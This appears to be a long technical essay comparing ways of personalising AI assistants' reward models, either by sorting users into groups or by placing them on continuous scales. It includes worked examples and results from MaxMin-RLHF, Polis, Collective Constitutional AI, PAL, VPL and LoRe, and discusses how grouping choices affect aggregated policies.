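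For an assistant that serves one person, a label should also predict better than the alternatives. Wu and Bodhwani ask whether an inferred group predicts a person's choices better than a few of that person's earlier answers would, and the same question applies to nationality. If country explains 10% of the variance in a value, knowing a user's country reduces the typical error of a guess by about 5%, because the remaining spread is √0.9, or 0.95, of the original. For attitudes to sexuality, where country explains 31%, the error falls by 17%. A single earlier answer that correlates at 0.5 with the attitude in question reduces it by 13%. Country is therefore a reasonable basis for a first guess about religion, sex and probably assisted death when the assistant knows nothing else. For most other values, the assistant would learn more from one relevant answer from the nurse than from her nationality.

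## AI preference models that sort people into groups

Developers can group people by country before anyone has used the assistant. They can also look for groups in people's choices between AI responses, or in their votes on how AI should behave. Some describe users by their demographics or by a persona, a short description of a kind of person.

### A reward model for each hidden group

A single reward model can serve the nurse's brother badly if most annotators (the people who compare responses for training) are like her. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved a lower limit on this error. The gap between the shared model's parameters and those that would suit a particular group is at least

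ε(1 − η) / (4D),

where η is the group's share of the population, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D is a cap on the numbers that describe a response. With two groups, ε is the same for both. If they make up 80% and 20% of the population, the minimum error is therefore four times as large for the smaller one. The proof assumes separate groups, but averaging also misrepresents people who are spread along a continuum. It is a good argument for having more than one reward function, and a weaker one for types.

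The researchers' solution is to fit one reward model per hidden group. They choose the number of groups in advance and then proceed much as in latent class analysis:

1. For each annotator, compute how probable each reward model makes that person's choices, and assign the person to the model with the highest probability.
2. Retrain each reward model on the choices of its own members.
3. Repeat until the models settle.

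This algorithm counts all of a person's choices towards the group she fits best, even if she fits another almost as well, whereas the usual algorithm for latent classes would count her partly towards each. Chakraborty and colleagues then train a single assistant, at each step improving it for whichever group it serves worst, so the nurse and her brother would still get the same assistant. To give them different ones, a developer would have to keep the reward models separate and assign each new user to one of them.

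In a small experiment with film reviews, 80% of the preference data favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training with a single reward model produced very positive reviews that were too long for the minority. The new method produced reviews that were both positive and short, though this was an easy case because the two preferences are compatible.

The larger experiments used more directly opposed groups. In one, half the annotators wanted answers an elementary school student could understand, and the other half wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could understand. After four rounds, the algorithm had put every annotator in the right group. The table compares the resulting assistant with assistants that learned from a single reward model and mixtures of the two groups. The win rate is how often GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred an assistant's answers to those of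 the model it started from.

| Training | Reward accuracy, school-level group | Reward accuracy, PhD-level group | Win rate, school-level group | Win rate, PhD-level group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, 1:1 mix | 67% | 70% | 56% | 52% |
| One reward model, 2:1 mix | 73% | 49% | 58% | 44% |
| One reward model, 10:1 mix | 72% | 42% | 55% | 45% |
| Two reward models (MaxMin) | – | – | 58% | 60% |

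The single reward model clearly fails the smaller group as the mix becomes less even. The advantage of two reward models is less certain. Their annotators were evenly split, so the fairest comparison is with the first row, where the larger of the two gaps in win rate is 8 percentage points, or about four answers on the 50 test prompts.

The annotators were GPT-4 following one of two opposite instructions. These instructions built the types into the data, so the perfect grouping is also not evidence about real people. Like Boutyline's simulations of opinion patterns, the experiment shows that the method can find groups if they exist.

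Other methods avoid parts of this design. *MPO* (2025) points to practical limitations of MaxMin-RLHF and proposes a way to mix preferences after training that uses less compute. PAL gives each user weights on a limited set of preference prototypes, which makes it a mixed membership model. GPO learns to predict a group's preferences from a few earlier ones. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) tested PAL and GPO on choices by real users in PRISM, a dataset of conversations that focuses on values and controversial subjects. PAL predicted 54–57% of the choices correctly and GPO 55–56%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by keeping only pairs of responses that five AI judges disagreed about. Still, these results are far from sorting everyone correctly in four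 rounds.

### Confident assignments of people in the middle

Suppose a developer has fitted a strict type and a lenient type, and members of each pick their own side 80% of the time. The nurse makes ten choices, seven strict and three lenient. Each strict choice is four times as likely from a strict person as from a lenient one (0.8 / 0.2), and each lenient choice is four times as likely from a lenient person. If the types are equally common, the odds that she is strict are

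4⁷ / 4³ = 4⁴ = 256 to 1.

Now suppose she is exactly in the middle and picks each side half the time. Her ten choices would split 7 to 3 or more, in one direction or the other, 34% of the time. They would split at least 6 to 4 in 75% of cases, and a 6 to 4 split already gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94% confidence. The model would therefore usually place her confidently in one type, and would place her in the opposite type if her next ten choices happened to lean the other way.

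The odds are correct if there are only two types. They compare "strict" with "lenient" and leave out "in between", so high confidence isn't evidence that the types exist. A developer can learn more by counting the people whose choices split almost evenly. With two equally common types, only 12% of people would split 5 to 5 or 6 to 4. If people's rates of choosing the strict side were instead spread evenly from 0% to 100%, 27% would.

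### How much a group leaves out

Groups can be useful summaries even without types, and how useful depends on how many dimensions people differ on. Suppose outlooks vary along one normally distributed dimension. If a developer cuts it at the mean and describes everyone by the average of their half, the two averages are 0.8 standard deviations above and below the mean. The variance between them is about 0.8², or 64% of the total. With the best possible cuts, more groups keep more of the variance:

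| Groups | Variance kept, one dimension |
|---|---|
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 81% |
| 4 | 88% |
| 8 | 97% |

A few groups therefore approximate a single dimension well. They do much worse if people differ on five independent, equally important dimensions. Two groups can separate people along only one of the five, so they keep 64% of a fifth of the variance, or 13%. Splitting all five dimensions in half would keep 64% of the total variance but create 2⁵, or 32, groups. Splitting each into four would create 1,024 groups, many with too few members to train a reward model.

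The nurse is strict about death and relaxed about everything else. A model that sorts users into two groups could capture her strictness about death if that were the main division among users, but if the main division were economic, we could infer almost nothing from her group about her view on the living will.

### Opinion groups in Polis

Polis is an open-source website where people vote on short statements about an issue and add their own. Taiwan, for example, used it when deciding how to regulate Uber. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how it finds opinion groups:

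1. It records each "agree" as +1, "disagree" as −1 and "pass" as 0, and fills in missing votes with the statement's average.
2. It compresses the votes into a two-dimensional map, using the two directions along which people's votes vary most.
3. It divides the people on the map into two, three, four and five groups with *k-means*, which places a centre for each group, assigns everyone to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
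4. It keeps the number of groups with the best *silhouette*, a measure of how much closer people are to their own group than to the next one.

The silhouette needs a second group for comparison, so this procedure always produces at least two groups. It also misses any groups that differ only in a direction the map leaves out. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations. Of those with a reported number of groups, 75% had two, the minimum. Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, each time starting from the previous result. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, their number changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually upwards. He doesn't claim that the new numbers are more accurate, but they show how much the number of groups can depend on a programming decision.

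Simulations suggest that k-means can find too many groups or too few. *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space* (2026) describes the groups that k-means finds in simulated normal data as arbitrary subdivisions of a continuous cloud. On other data simulated to contain distinct groups, the silhouette score was highest for two groups with ordinary k-means and for four with a variant that compares only the direction of each profile. Finding two groups is therefore compatible with a continuum, two types or several.

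### A constitution from two groups

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to write rules for an AI model. They planned to train the model with constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns to follow a written list of principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) reports that 1,002 American adults contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, except that everyone had to be somewhat familiar with generative AI. Moderators removed duplicates and irrelevant or unusable statements, leaving 275. Participants cast about 34 votes each, so Polis had to fill in most of the table of votes.

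Polis found two groups, with 708 and 386 members. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* explains that these add up to more than the 1,002 participants because they come from the data before cleaning. The groups disagreed about little. On the median statement, the shares of votes for "agree" and "disagree" differed by 75 percentage points, and Huang and colleagues conclude that participants mostly agreed on how chatbots should behave. Polis always sorts people into at least two groups, so finding two is little evidence against that conclusion.

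The groups mattered for which statements became principles. The team ranked the statements by *group-aware consensus*:

consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

The team took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score among them was 0.723. A statement equally popular in both groups therefore needed about 85% in favour in each, and no statement could qualify with less than 72% in either group. Merging similar statements left 75 principles.

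Here is an invented example, with 65% of participants in group A.

| Statement | Agree, group A | Agree, group B | Agree overall | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 98% | 70% | 88% | 0.69 |
| Y | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

X has more supporters, but only Y passes. If the algorithm had grouped people by some other disagreement, so that 88% of each group accepted X, X would have scored about 0.78 and passed too. The same votes can therefore produce different principles depending on how the algorithm groups the voters.

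The rule still has a sensible aim, even if the groups are just two halves of a continuum, because it favors statements that people on both sides of a main disagreement accept. Small and colleagues present it as protection against the tyranny of the majority. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) nevertheless describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority", and for small minorities this is right, because an unusual moral outlook has little influence under the rule unless it is common enough to shape a group. Suppose 5% of participants reject a statement that everyone else accepts, and all of them are in group B. Group B's agreement falls only to 86%, so the statement scores 0.86 and becomes a principle.

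Two of the excluded statements were about how the AI should balance individuals against society. One put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support across the groups. Many of the adopted principles are uncontroversial, such as choosing the response that is "most respectful". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model. The nurse and her brother could both accept every principle and still want different answers about assisted death.

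### Demographics and personas

Demographic labels require no clustering, but they are often poor predictors. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared them with a person's earlier ratings and with *value profiles*, short descriptions of the person's values that a language model wrote from those ratings. A second model predicted the person's other ratings from the demographics, the earlier ratings or the profile. The researchers measured how much each improved the predictions over knowing nothing about the person.

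Demographics added little, and the gain was usually not significant. The exception was OpinionQA, a set of American opinion surveys, where political affiliation was highly predictive. Value profiles kept over 70% of the useful information in the earlier ratings on all four large datasets, and they beat demographics on every dataset that had both, except OpinionQA. Demographics also helped little in Ryan and colleagues' tests on PRISM. Language models correctly predicted 54–55% of choices when the prompt listed a user's demographics and 52–54% when it didn't, and the largest of the three models gained nothing.

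Sorensen and colleagues then looked for groups by choosing a few profiles and assigning each person to the one that best predicted their ratings. Two groups kept 60% of the useful information on DICES, a dataset of judgements about toxic chatbot conversations, and 51% on OpinionQA, where eight groups did about as well as a separate profile for each person. On both datasets, a few of these groups also predicted ratings better than the best single demographic category. The researchers suggest most raters may fall into a few "modes" of agreement.

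A single dimension would give much the same result. Splitting it into two parts keeps 64% of the variance, and splitting it into eight keeps 97%. This comparison is rough because variance is not the same as useful information. The two DICES profiles also sound like opposite ends of one scale, since one describes a high tolerance for offensive language and the other a sensitivity to potential harm.

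Sorting raters into groups kept less of the information in the other two large datasets, one on hate speech and one on moral judgements. Sorensen and colleagues say that either the method missed the best groups or the differences between these raters are harder to categorise. Differences along several independent dimensions would have this effect. But the "raters" in the moral dataset were thousands of separate values, rights and duties rather than people, so that dataset can't show whether people's moral outlooks form groups.

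Persona prompts can also hide differences among the people they describe. Sorensen and colleagues cite work by Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) and Wang and colleagues (2025) in which group-based models understated the variation within groups, and work by Cheng and colleagues (2023) on stereotyping. Biased training data may explain some of this, but a label can have the same effect even if the model has perfect data on the group's opinions. In the Pew survey, 59% of American Catholics regarded doctor-assisted death as acceptable or as not a moral issue. If a model is told only that each user is Catholic, its most accurate strategy is to predict the majority view for everyone, which will be right 59% of the time. If it varied its predictions at random to match the real 59–41 split, it would be right only 52% of the time. Rewarding a model for accurate predictions about individuals will therefore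 make it portray Catholics as more alike than they are, unless it has other information about each person.

### The case for groups

Models that sort people into groups need little data from each person. Ryan and colleagues note that users often supply only 5 to 15 preference pairs, far too few to train a reward model for each user. With four equal groups of 250 people and ten choices per person, each group's model can learn from 2,500 choices. If the groups are real, three matching choices from a new user give odds of 64 to 1 in the earlier example. Sharing data within groups is an advantage over modelling each person alone, but not necessarily over using dimensions, because models with continuous scales can also learn from similar users.

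Groups are also easier for people to understand. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, admits that k-means can find only a very limited range of patterns, but values it for being predictable and easy to interpret. Sorensen and colleagues' groups each come with a description in plain English. If the nurse's assistant showed her its description of her group, she could say that it was wrong about her, which would be harder to do with a list of coordinates. Sorensen and colleagues also argue that values may be a fairer basis for representing someone than demographics, because people can choose their values but not their country of birth.

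Privacy is another reason for grouping, and Sorensen and colleagues give it for their own method. A record that puts the nurse in one of eight groups contains much less about her than a detailed profile of her values. But even a coarse label can be sensitive. One of their OpinionQA groups consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives, although the algorithm never saw anyone's political affiliation. If the nurse were in that group, a developer who stored only her group number could still make a good guess about her politics.

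## AI preference models that place people on continuous scales

An assistant that stores a user embedding for the nurse, and not a group label, needs a rule for turning her numbers into rewards. In the simplest version, every response has scores on a few features, which are the same for all users, and each user has a weight for each feature. The reward for person i from response y to prompt x is

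r_i(x, y) = w_i · f(x, y) = w_i1 × f_1(x, y) + … + w_iJ × f_J(x, y),

where f(x, y) is the list of J feature scores and w_i, the list of weights, is the user embedding. The Bradley–Terry formula then turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that the person prefers one response to the other.

### Estimating one person's weights

Suppose answers vary on two features, how strongly they stress preserving life and how plainly they are written. The nurse makes ten choices between answers that are equally plain but differ by one point on preserving life, and she picks the more protective answer eight times. Her weight on that feature is the log-odds of that choice, ln(8/2), or 1.39. In ten more choices, the answers differ only in plainness, by one point, and she picks the plainer one six times, which gives a weight of ln(6/4), or 0.41.

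The developers can now predict how she would choose between two answers she has never compared. If answer A is one point more protective than answer B but two points less plain, A's score for her is 1.39 − 0.81 = 0.58 higher, and she should prefer it 64% of the time. If her brother likes plain answers as much as she does but has a weight of −1.39 on preserving life, he should prefer A only 10% of the time.

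Real responses differ on many features at once, so developers estimate all the weights together by logistic regression. A few choices leave the weights very uncertain. Even if eight of the nurse's ten choices were protective, a 95% interval for her first weight would run from about −0.2 to 2.9. If she made only three choices, all protective, the best-fitting weight would be infinite.

Developers therefore add a penalty for large weights. With a penalty of w²/2, three protective choices out of three give a weight of 0.88 and a 71% chance that the next choice is protective too. In the earlier example with two types, the prediction after three matching strict choices would be not much higher, at 79%. The odds that the person was strict were 64 to 1, but strict people chose the strict side only 80% of the time.

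### Learning the features

An algorithm can learn the features from users' choices, so developers don't have to pick them by hand. Users' preferences can be laid out in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, where each cell holds the log-odds that the user prefers the first response. If the weighted-sum model is right, every row is a weighted sum of the same J underlying rows. The algorithm searches for the underlying rows and weights that best fit the few choices each user has made, much as a film website predicts a viewer's ratings from those of other viewers.

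Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, first use a standard method to break the table of choices into its main patterns. They then train a neural network to compute the features from the text of a prompt and response, and adjust the features and weights together until they fit the choices well. For a new user, they keep the features fixed and estimate only the weights. Each time, they ask the user to compare the pair of responses whose outcome is most uncertain given the answers so far. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones, while training a separate reward model for each user took over 500 comparisons.

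They also tested the method on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. After each volunteer had made 15 comparisons, the group preferred personalised answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time (95% interval 57% to 77%). The features came from simulated users who differed in traits such as length, formality and humour, so the result concerns style rather than moral outlook. The volunteers did not judge answers tailored to somebody else, so part of the gain could come from changes that most people would like.

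*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method called low-rank reward modelling. An existing reward model describes each response with 4,096 numbers, and the method learns to reduce these to a few "basis" rewards. Unlike Shenfeld and colleagues' method, it requires each person's weights to be zero or more and to sum to one, so everyone is a blend of the basis rewards. If the nurse likes cautious answers and her brother dislikes them, the model therefore needs one basis reward for caution and another for its opposite.

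### Prototypes and encoders

PAL applies the same restriction to prototypes, which are typical sets of preferences. A person's "ideal point" is a weighted average of the prototypes, and responses that match it better score higher. As in mixed membership models of survey answers, pure types are the corners of a continuum, and there may be nobody at a corner.

One version of PAL scores a response by its distance from a person's ideal point, so it can represent someone who prefers a moderate amount of something. If f is the amount of caution in a response and a is the person's ideal amount, the reward is −(f − a)², which is highest when f equals a. A positive weight on caution alone would always favor more of it. The squared reward expands to −f² + 2af − a², and the last term doesn't affect comparisons because it is the same for every response. The other two terms are a weighted sum of two features,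 f² with a weight of −1 for everybody and f with a personal weight of 2a. A weighted sum can therefore also describe moderate tastes if the learned features include f².

In 2024, Poddar and colleagues proposed *variational preference learning* (VPL), which trains an encoder, a neural network that turns a person's earlier choices directly into an embedding, instead of solving for each new person's weights. According to Ryan and colleagues, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each number in the embedding. During training, the algorithm draws the embedding at random from that distribution, which pushes the model to make similar predictions for people with nearby embeddings. A second network computes the reward from the embedding and a response. This network does not have to use a weighted sum, so it can represent someone who wants plain language only when the subject is death.

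The drawback of this flexibility is that the encoder must learn from other users how choices translate into positions. In simulations by Shenfeld and colleagues, going from 5 to 20 answers raised VPL's score from 78% to 80%, but their own method's score from 77% to 85%. Bose and colleagues also found that VPL's embeddings barely changed as new users made more choices.

### Results on real users

Ryan and colleagues compared PAL and VPL with their own method, SynthesizeMe, which describes each user in words. A language model generates possible reasons for each of the user's choices, keeps those that help predict other choices, and writes a persona from them. The full method adds some of the user's past choices as examples. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted real users' choices with an 8-billion-parameter model. The choices come from PRISM, the dataset on values and controversial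 subjects, and Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models.

| Method | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, no personal information | 52.8% | 53.7% |
| Language model with persona and examples | 55.2% | 61.6% |
| PAL | 54.2% | 56.7% |
| VPL | 58.2% | 54.9% |
| One fine-tuned reward model for everyone | 64.3% | 68.3% |
| The same reward model with personas and examples | 62.7% | 69.7% |

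VPL beat the personas on PRISM but did worse than them on Chatbot Arena, where the test had only 89 users and the margins of error overlap. A single reward model for everyone did better than any of these methods, and adding personas to it made no clear difference.

The comparison is uneven because the single reward model learned from all the available data, while the personalised methods learned from a filtered subset. Also, most users may have preferred the same answer in many of the test pairs, even though AI judges disagreed about all of them. Still, the results show how much a developer can gain from building a good model of shared preferences before modelling individual ones.

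Bose and colleagues report a much larger benefit from personalisation. They split PRISM's users in half, learned the basis rewards from one half, and estimated weights for each person in the other half from about four conversations. They did the same with 40 workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, using 50 choices from each new person.

| Method | PRISM, people in training | PRISM, new people | Reddit, new people |
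|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 64.0% | 61.0% | 64.3% |
| VPL | 64.6% | 58.2% | 62.7% |
| PAL | 70.8% | 59.0% | 63.8% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 71.0% | 66.7% |

PAL did well on people in its training data and poorly on new ones, which suggests it had fitted quirks of the first group. LoRe gained 10 percentage points on new PRISM users from very little data, but only about 2 points on Reddit from 50 choices per person. Opinions on controversial subjects may vary more than tastes in summaries, which would explain some of the difference. It would help to know LoRe's accuracy when each new user is given a random stranger's weights. If it stayed near 71%, the gain would have little to do with the individual.

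The wider evidence is also mixed. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) cites work by Rezk and colleagues in which models without personalisation often matched or beat personalised ones. Researchers usually test older methods as baselines for a new one, and the new one usually wins. Ryan and colleagues deserve credit for publishing a table that shows a rival method ahead of theirs on PRISM.

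### How many dimensions people need

Shenfeld and colleagues found that six features were about enough for PRISM. With 40 choices per person, adding more features improved accuracy little. The prompts and user profiles came from real participants, but GPT-4o made the choices, so the finding applies to GPT-4o's simulation of those people. Bose and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 basis rewards and kept the number that predicted best, but didn't report what it was. Ryan and colleagues fixed PAL at two prototypes, which placed every user somewhere on a single line. Their test therefore put PAL at a disadvantage if people differ in more than one way.

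The best number of features also depends on how many choices each person makes. Suppose people's weights on some feature vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 40 choices between answers that differ by one point on that feature, the typical error in estimating a person's weight is about 0.32, so a developer would do better to give everyone the average weight. With 400 choices, the error falls to 0.1 and the feature becomes worth including, even though people differ no more than before.

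The number of basis rewards also doesn't show whether people fall into types or vary along dimensions. Six basis rewards can describe either a population that varies smoothly or six types of people, with each type putting all its weight on a different reward. A developer could plot the estimated weights and look for clusters, but errors as large as those in the nurse's example would blur any that existed.

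A continuous model seems to work well even when people fall into distinct types. Bose and colleagues simulated users as blends of ten existing reward models. In one population, almost everyone followed a single reward model, and their continuous model, LoRe, predicted new users' choices with 93% accuracy, compared with 86% for one shared model. In the most blended population, LoRe scored 96% and the shared model 93%. They call this population "near uniform", but its users' blends were still lopsided. Two random draws from a typical user's weights would pick the same reward model 55% of the time, compared with 10% for an even blend. The simulation is therefore little evidence of how well LoRe would handle people who are spread throughout the middle.

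### When differences between users help

Disagreement among users can help a personalised reward model learn, even though it makes a single shared model worse. Kang studies a learner that assumes the weighted-sum form, repeatedly offers responses, and updates its features and weights after each choice. *Regret* is the total reward that users lose because the learner did not recommend their best response. Kang proves that regret can stay below a fixed ceiling however long the learner runs, if users' weights vary in every direction that could change which response is best. Otherwise, for a broad class of learners, regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions.

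The two features from the nurse's example show why variety in users' priorities matters. If every user cared exactly twice as much about protecting life as about plainness, their choices would reveal only the combined score, 2 × protection + plainness. The developers could not separate the two features, so they would have no good way to serve a newcomer who cared only about plainness.

This kind of diversity does not require a continuum. Two types, one caring only about preserving life and the other only about plainness, would be diverse enough for two features. Kang also assumes that each user's best response beats every other by some minimum margin, which may fail when the nurse finds two answers about equally good.

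### Learning without knowing who chose

All these methods need data showing which choices came from the same person. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) try to do without this information. They describe each option as a list of numbers and subtract the rejected option's numbers from the chosen option's. They then use principal component analysis to find the directions in which these differences vary most. Each direction and its opposite become possible preferences, and a new user's answers determine how much weight each one gets.

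However, disagreement and indifference look the same in anonymous choices. Suppose answers vary greatly in length but no user cares about it. The chosen answer will be much longer about half the time and much shorter the other half, so length will look like an important direction. The same pattern would appear if half the users loved long answers and half hated them. Records of who made each choice would distinguish the two cases, because in the second the same people would keep choosing long answers. Without such records, the new user's choices have to show which directions matter.

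Kalra and colleagues tested the method on simulated driving and robot tasks. In a task where a robot arm could reach for four goals, it predicted preferences with 94% accuracy without user identities and 93% with them, while VPL reached only 52% even with identities. In a simulated kitchen with four tasks, the method's accuracy without identities was 72%, but a robot trained on the resulting rewards completed the user's preferred task in only about 5% of attempts, compared with 66% when identities were available. Each simulated user wanted exactly one objective, so these were pure types, and the method has not yet been tested on people with mixed moral views.

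### Differences in strength

Two people can want the same thing with different intensity. If the nurse picks the cautious answer 90% of the time and a colleague picks it 60% of the time, the nurse's weight on caution is 2.2 and the colleague's is 0.41. A model whose weights must sum to one has trouble representing this difference, because it can't scale all of a person's weights up or down together.

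*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) models this variation directly. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO uses a fixed number, β, to represent how sharply people distinguish between better and worse responses. MixDPO learns a distribution of β from the data, without needing to know who made each choice. In tests, GPT-4-Turbo compared a small model's responses with those of the model it was trained from. On PRISM, one version of MixDPO raised the small model's win rate from 51% to 62%. On a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, the same version lowered the win rate from 69% to 58%, while another version raised it slightly.

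The researchers read a wide distribution of β as a sign of diverse preferences in a dataset. But β is always positive, so, as Imai and colleagues acknowledge, people can differ only in how strongly they respond to one shared idea of quality. The nurse's brother, who picks the cautious answer 10% of the time, would need a negative β. A mixture of clear and ambiguous questions could widen the distribution even if everyone had the same outlook. MixDPO therefore describes variation in a dataset and does not place individual people on a scale.

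### What the numbers leave out

A learned dimension may have no natural name. Shenfeld and colleagues note that many sets of features can give the same predictions. In the two-feature example, we could replace protection and plainness with their sum and difference. The nurse's weights would change from 1.39 and 0.41 to 0.90 and 0.49, and every prediction would stay the same. Requiring weights to sum to one rules out some of these alternatives, but if all the users are near the middle of a triangle, many other triangles could also contain them.

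Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name their dimensions from the responses at each end, and got labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". These matched some of the traits they had built into the data. With real moral views, there would be no built-in traits to check the labels against. SynthesizeMe writes its personas in words, so there are no dimensions to name, but the descriptions can still be wrong. Ryan and colleagues asked a language model whether each persona matched what that PRISM user had said they wanted from an AI system. For personas written by the largest model, it rated the match as strong 56% of the time, compared with about 47% when users were paired with other users' personas.

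Embeddings are also less private than group labels. Six weights, each rounded to one of four levels, allow 4,096 combinations, while a system with eight groups has only eight labels. Learning the features from anonymous choices would help protect the people who supplied the training data, but it would do little for the nurse, because the assistant still has to use her own choices and store her weights.

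Using one set of features for everyone assumes that people base their judgments on the same things. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, asked 21 people to judge whether an agent gathering apples in a simulated orchard behaved respectfully. The participants used 12 features in total, such as whether the agent stayed in its own part of the orchard. One person used a single feature and three used seven. On average, two people shared only 36% of the features that either of them used. Among nine people judging dilemmas for a self-driving car, the average was 46%.

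People who consider few of the same features can still share one feature list in a model, because a person who ignores a feature can have a weight of zero on it. The rules for combining features are harder to model. Most participants used conditions and priorities, so one feature could matter only after another had been satisfied. A weighted sum can express such a rule only if the combination is added as a feature, which means estimating another weight from the same few choices. In principle, encoders such as VPL's can represent these rules without added features, but they usually need more data to learn them.

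### Whether there is a settled preference to measure

Every method so far assumes that people have preferences before the system asks. Blair and colleagues doubt this for unfamiliar questions, where people may work out what they want as they go. In their system, a language model shows the user examples, asks for a critique, guesses which features the user relies on and suggests others to consider. A language model then uses the whole conversation to predict how that user would judge new cases.

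Compared with collecting explained examples without the discussion, this guided reflection improved accuracy from 59% to 68% in the orchard study and from 53% to 65% in the study of self-driving cars. The second estimate is very uncertain because it comes from nine people. Participants also labelled the test cases after the discussion. If the discussion changed their views, a model with access to it would have an advantage over one without it, even if neither captured their original views.

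Several participants in the orchard study revised their definition of respect after seeing examples that challenged it, or after the system suggested features they hadn't considered. Others kept their original view. Reflection may have helped people discover what they already cared about, or the system may have talked them into something new. Better predictions afterwards are consistent with either explanation.

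User embeddings handle a change of mind badly. Suppose the nurse picks the protective answer in eight of ten choices, cares for a patient whose death goes badly, and then picks it in two of the next ten. Pooling the twenty choices gives a weight of zero, which describes someone who doesn't care about the issue. The developers could count recent choices more heavily, but they would then have fewer choices to learn from. They would also need to tell whether her experience with the patient or the assistant's choice of questions had changed her mind.

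## How the choice changes whose values count

Some disagreements can't be settled by giving each person a different answer. For example, a hospital that puts an AI assistant on its website may need one policy on how cautiously the assistant discusses assisted death. The assistant's developers then have to combine people's views, and the result can depend on how they divide people into groups.

### The same views, cut in different places

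Suppose that views on caution follow a standard normal distribution, with higher numbers for people who want more of it. A person's loss is the squared distance between her view and the policy, so someone at 2 loses 4 if the policy is 0 and 1 if the policy is 1. For any group of people and any policy t,

average loss = variance of the group's views + (group's average view − t)².

The simplest rule minimises the average loss of the whole population. That loss is 1 + t², which is smallest at t = 0. Grouping people doesn't change this result if each group is weighted by its size, because the weighted losses add up to the same total however people are grouped.

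Another rule minimises the average loss of whichever group does worse. Chakraborty and colleagues based their MaxMin method on this idea, taken from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions. If the developers split the population at the median, the two halves have average views of −0.80 and +0.80 and the same variance. Moving the policy from 0 in either direction raises one half's average loss, so this rule also picks 0.

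Now suppose the developers treat the most cautious tenth, everyone above 1.28, as a group. Its average view is 1.755 and its variance is 0.169. The other nine tenths have an average of −0.195 and a variance of 0.712. At a policy of 0, the cautious tenth loses 3.25 on average and the rest lose 0.75, so the rule raises t until the two losses are equal:

0.169 + (1.755 − t)² = 0.712 + (−0.195 − t)²

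3.249 − 3.510t = 0.750 + 0.390t

t = 2.499 / 3.900 = 0.64.

Both groups now lose 1.41 on average, so the population's average loss has risen from 1 to 1.41. 63% of people are closer to the old policy than to the new one.

With normally distributed views, this rule always sets the policy at half the cutoff, which here is half of 1.28, or 0.64. A smaller group at the edge has a higher cutoff, so it moves the policy further. The table also includes a rule that gives every group equal weight, whatever its size. *Tight Bounds On the Distortion of Randomized and Deterministic Distributed Voting* (2025) calls this equal-weight rule *average of averages* and the worst-off-group rule *maximum of averages*.

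| Rule | Groups | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss of all people | Any | 0 |
| Worst-off group | Two halves | 0 |
| Worst-off group | Top tenth, everyone else | 0.64 |
| Worst-off group | Top hundredth, everyone else | 1.16 |
| Worst-off group | Top tenth, bottom tenth, middle | 0 |
| Equal weight for each group | Top tenth, everyone else | 0.78 |
| Equal weight for each group | Top tenth, everyone else split into two equal groups | 0.45 |

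Each person's views are the same in every row. The last two rows illustrate a problem Wu and Bodhwani point out, that when every group has equal weight, splitting one perspective into two groups can increase its influence.

The calculation uses only each group's average and variance, so it gives 0.64 whether the cautious tenth is a real type or the tail of a continuum, but the case for accepting that result depends on which it is. If the tenth is a religious community whose views are close together and far from everyone else's, the shift protects a minority that would otherwise lose over four times as much as the rest. If it is a tail, the policy has shifted because the analyst chose a cutoff that puts someone at 1.29 in the minority and someone at 1.27 in the majority, although they want almost the same thing.

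Developers can check for this by moving the cutoff. On the continuum, treating the top 5% as the group gives a policy of 0.82, and treating the top 15% gives 0.52. If there were a real gap between two types, any cutoff within it would produce the same groups and the same policy.

### Who is worst off?

The worst-off-group rule resembles the philosopher John Rawls's *difference principle*, which requires a society to arrange economic inequalities so that they benefit its least advantaged members as much as possible. Rawls faced the same problem with income, which is clearly a continuum. He suggested counting as least advantaged the people with less than half the median income, or those who earn less than the average unskilled worker. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, quote his admission that any such cutoff is "to a certain extent ad hoc".

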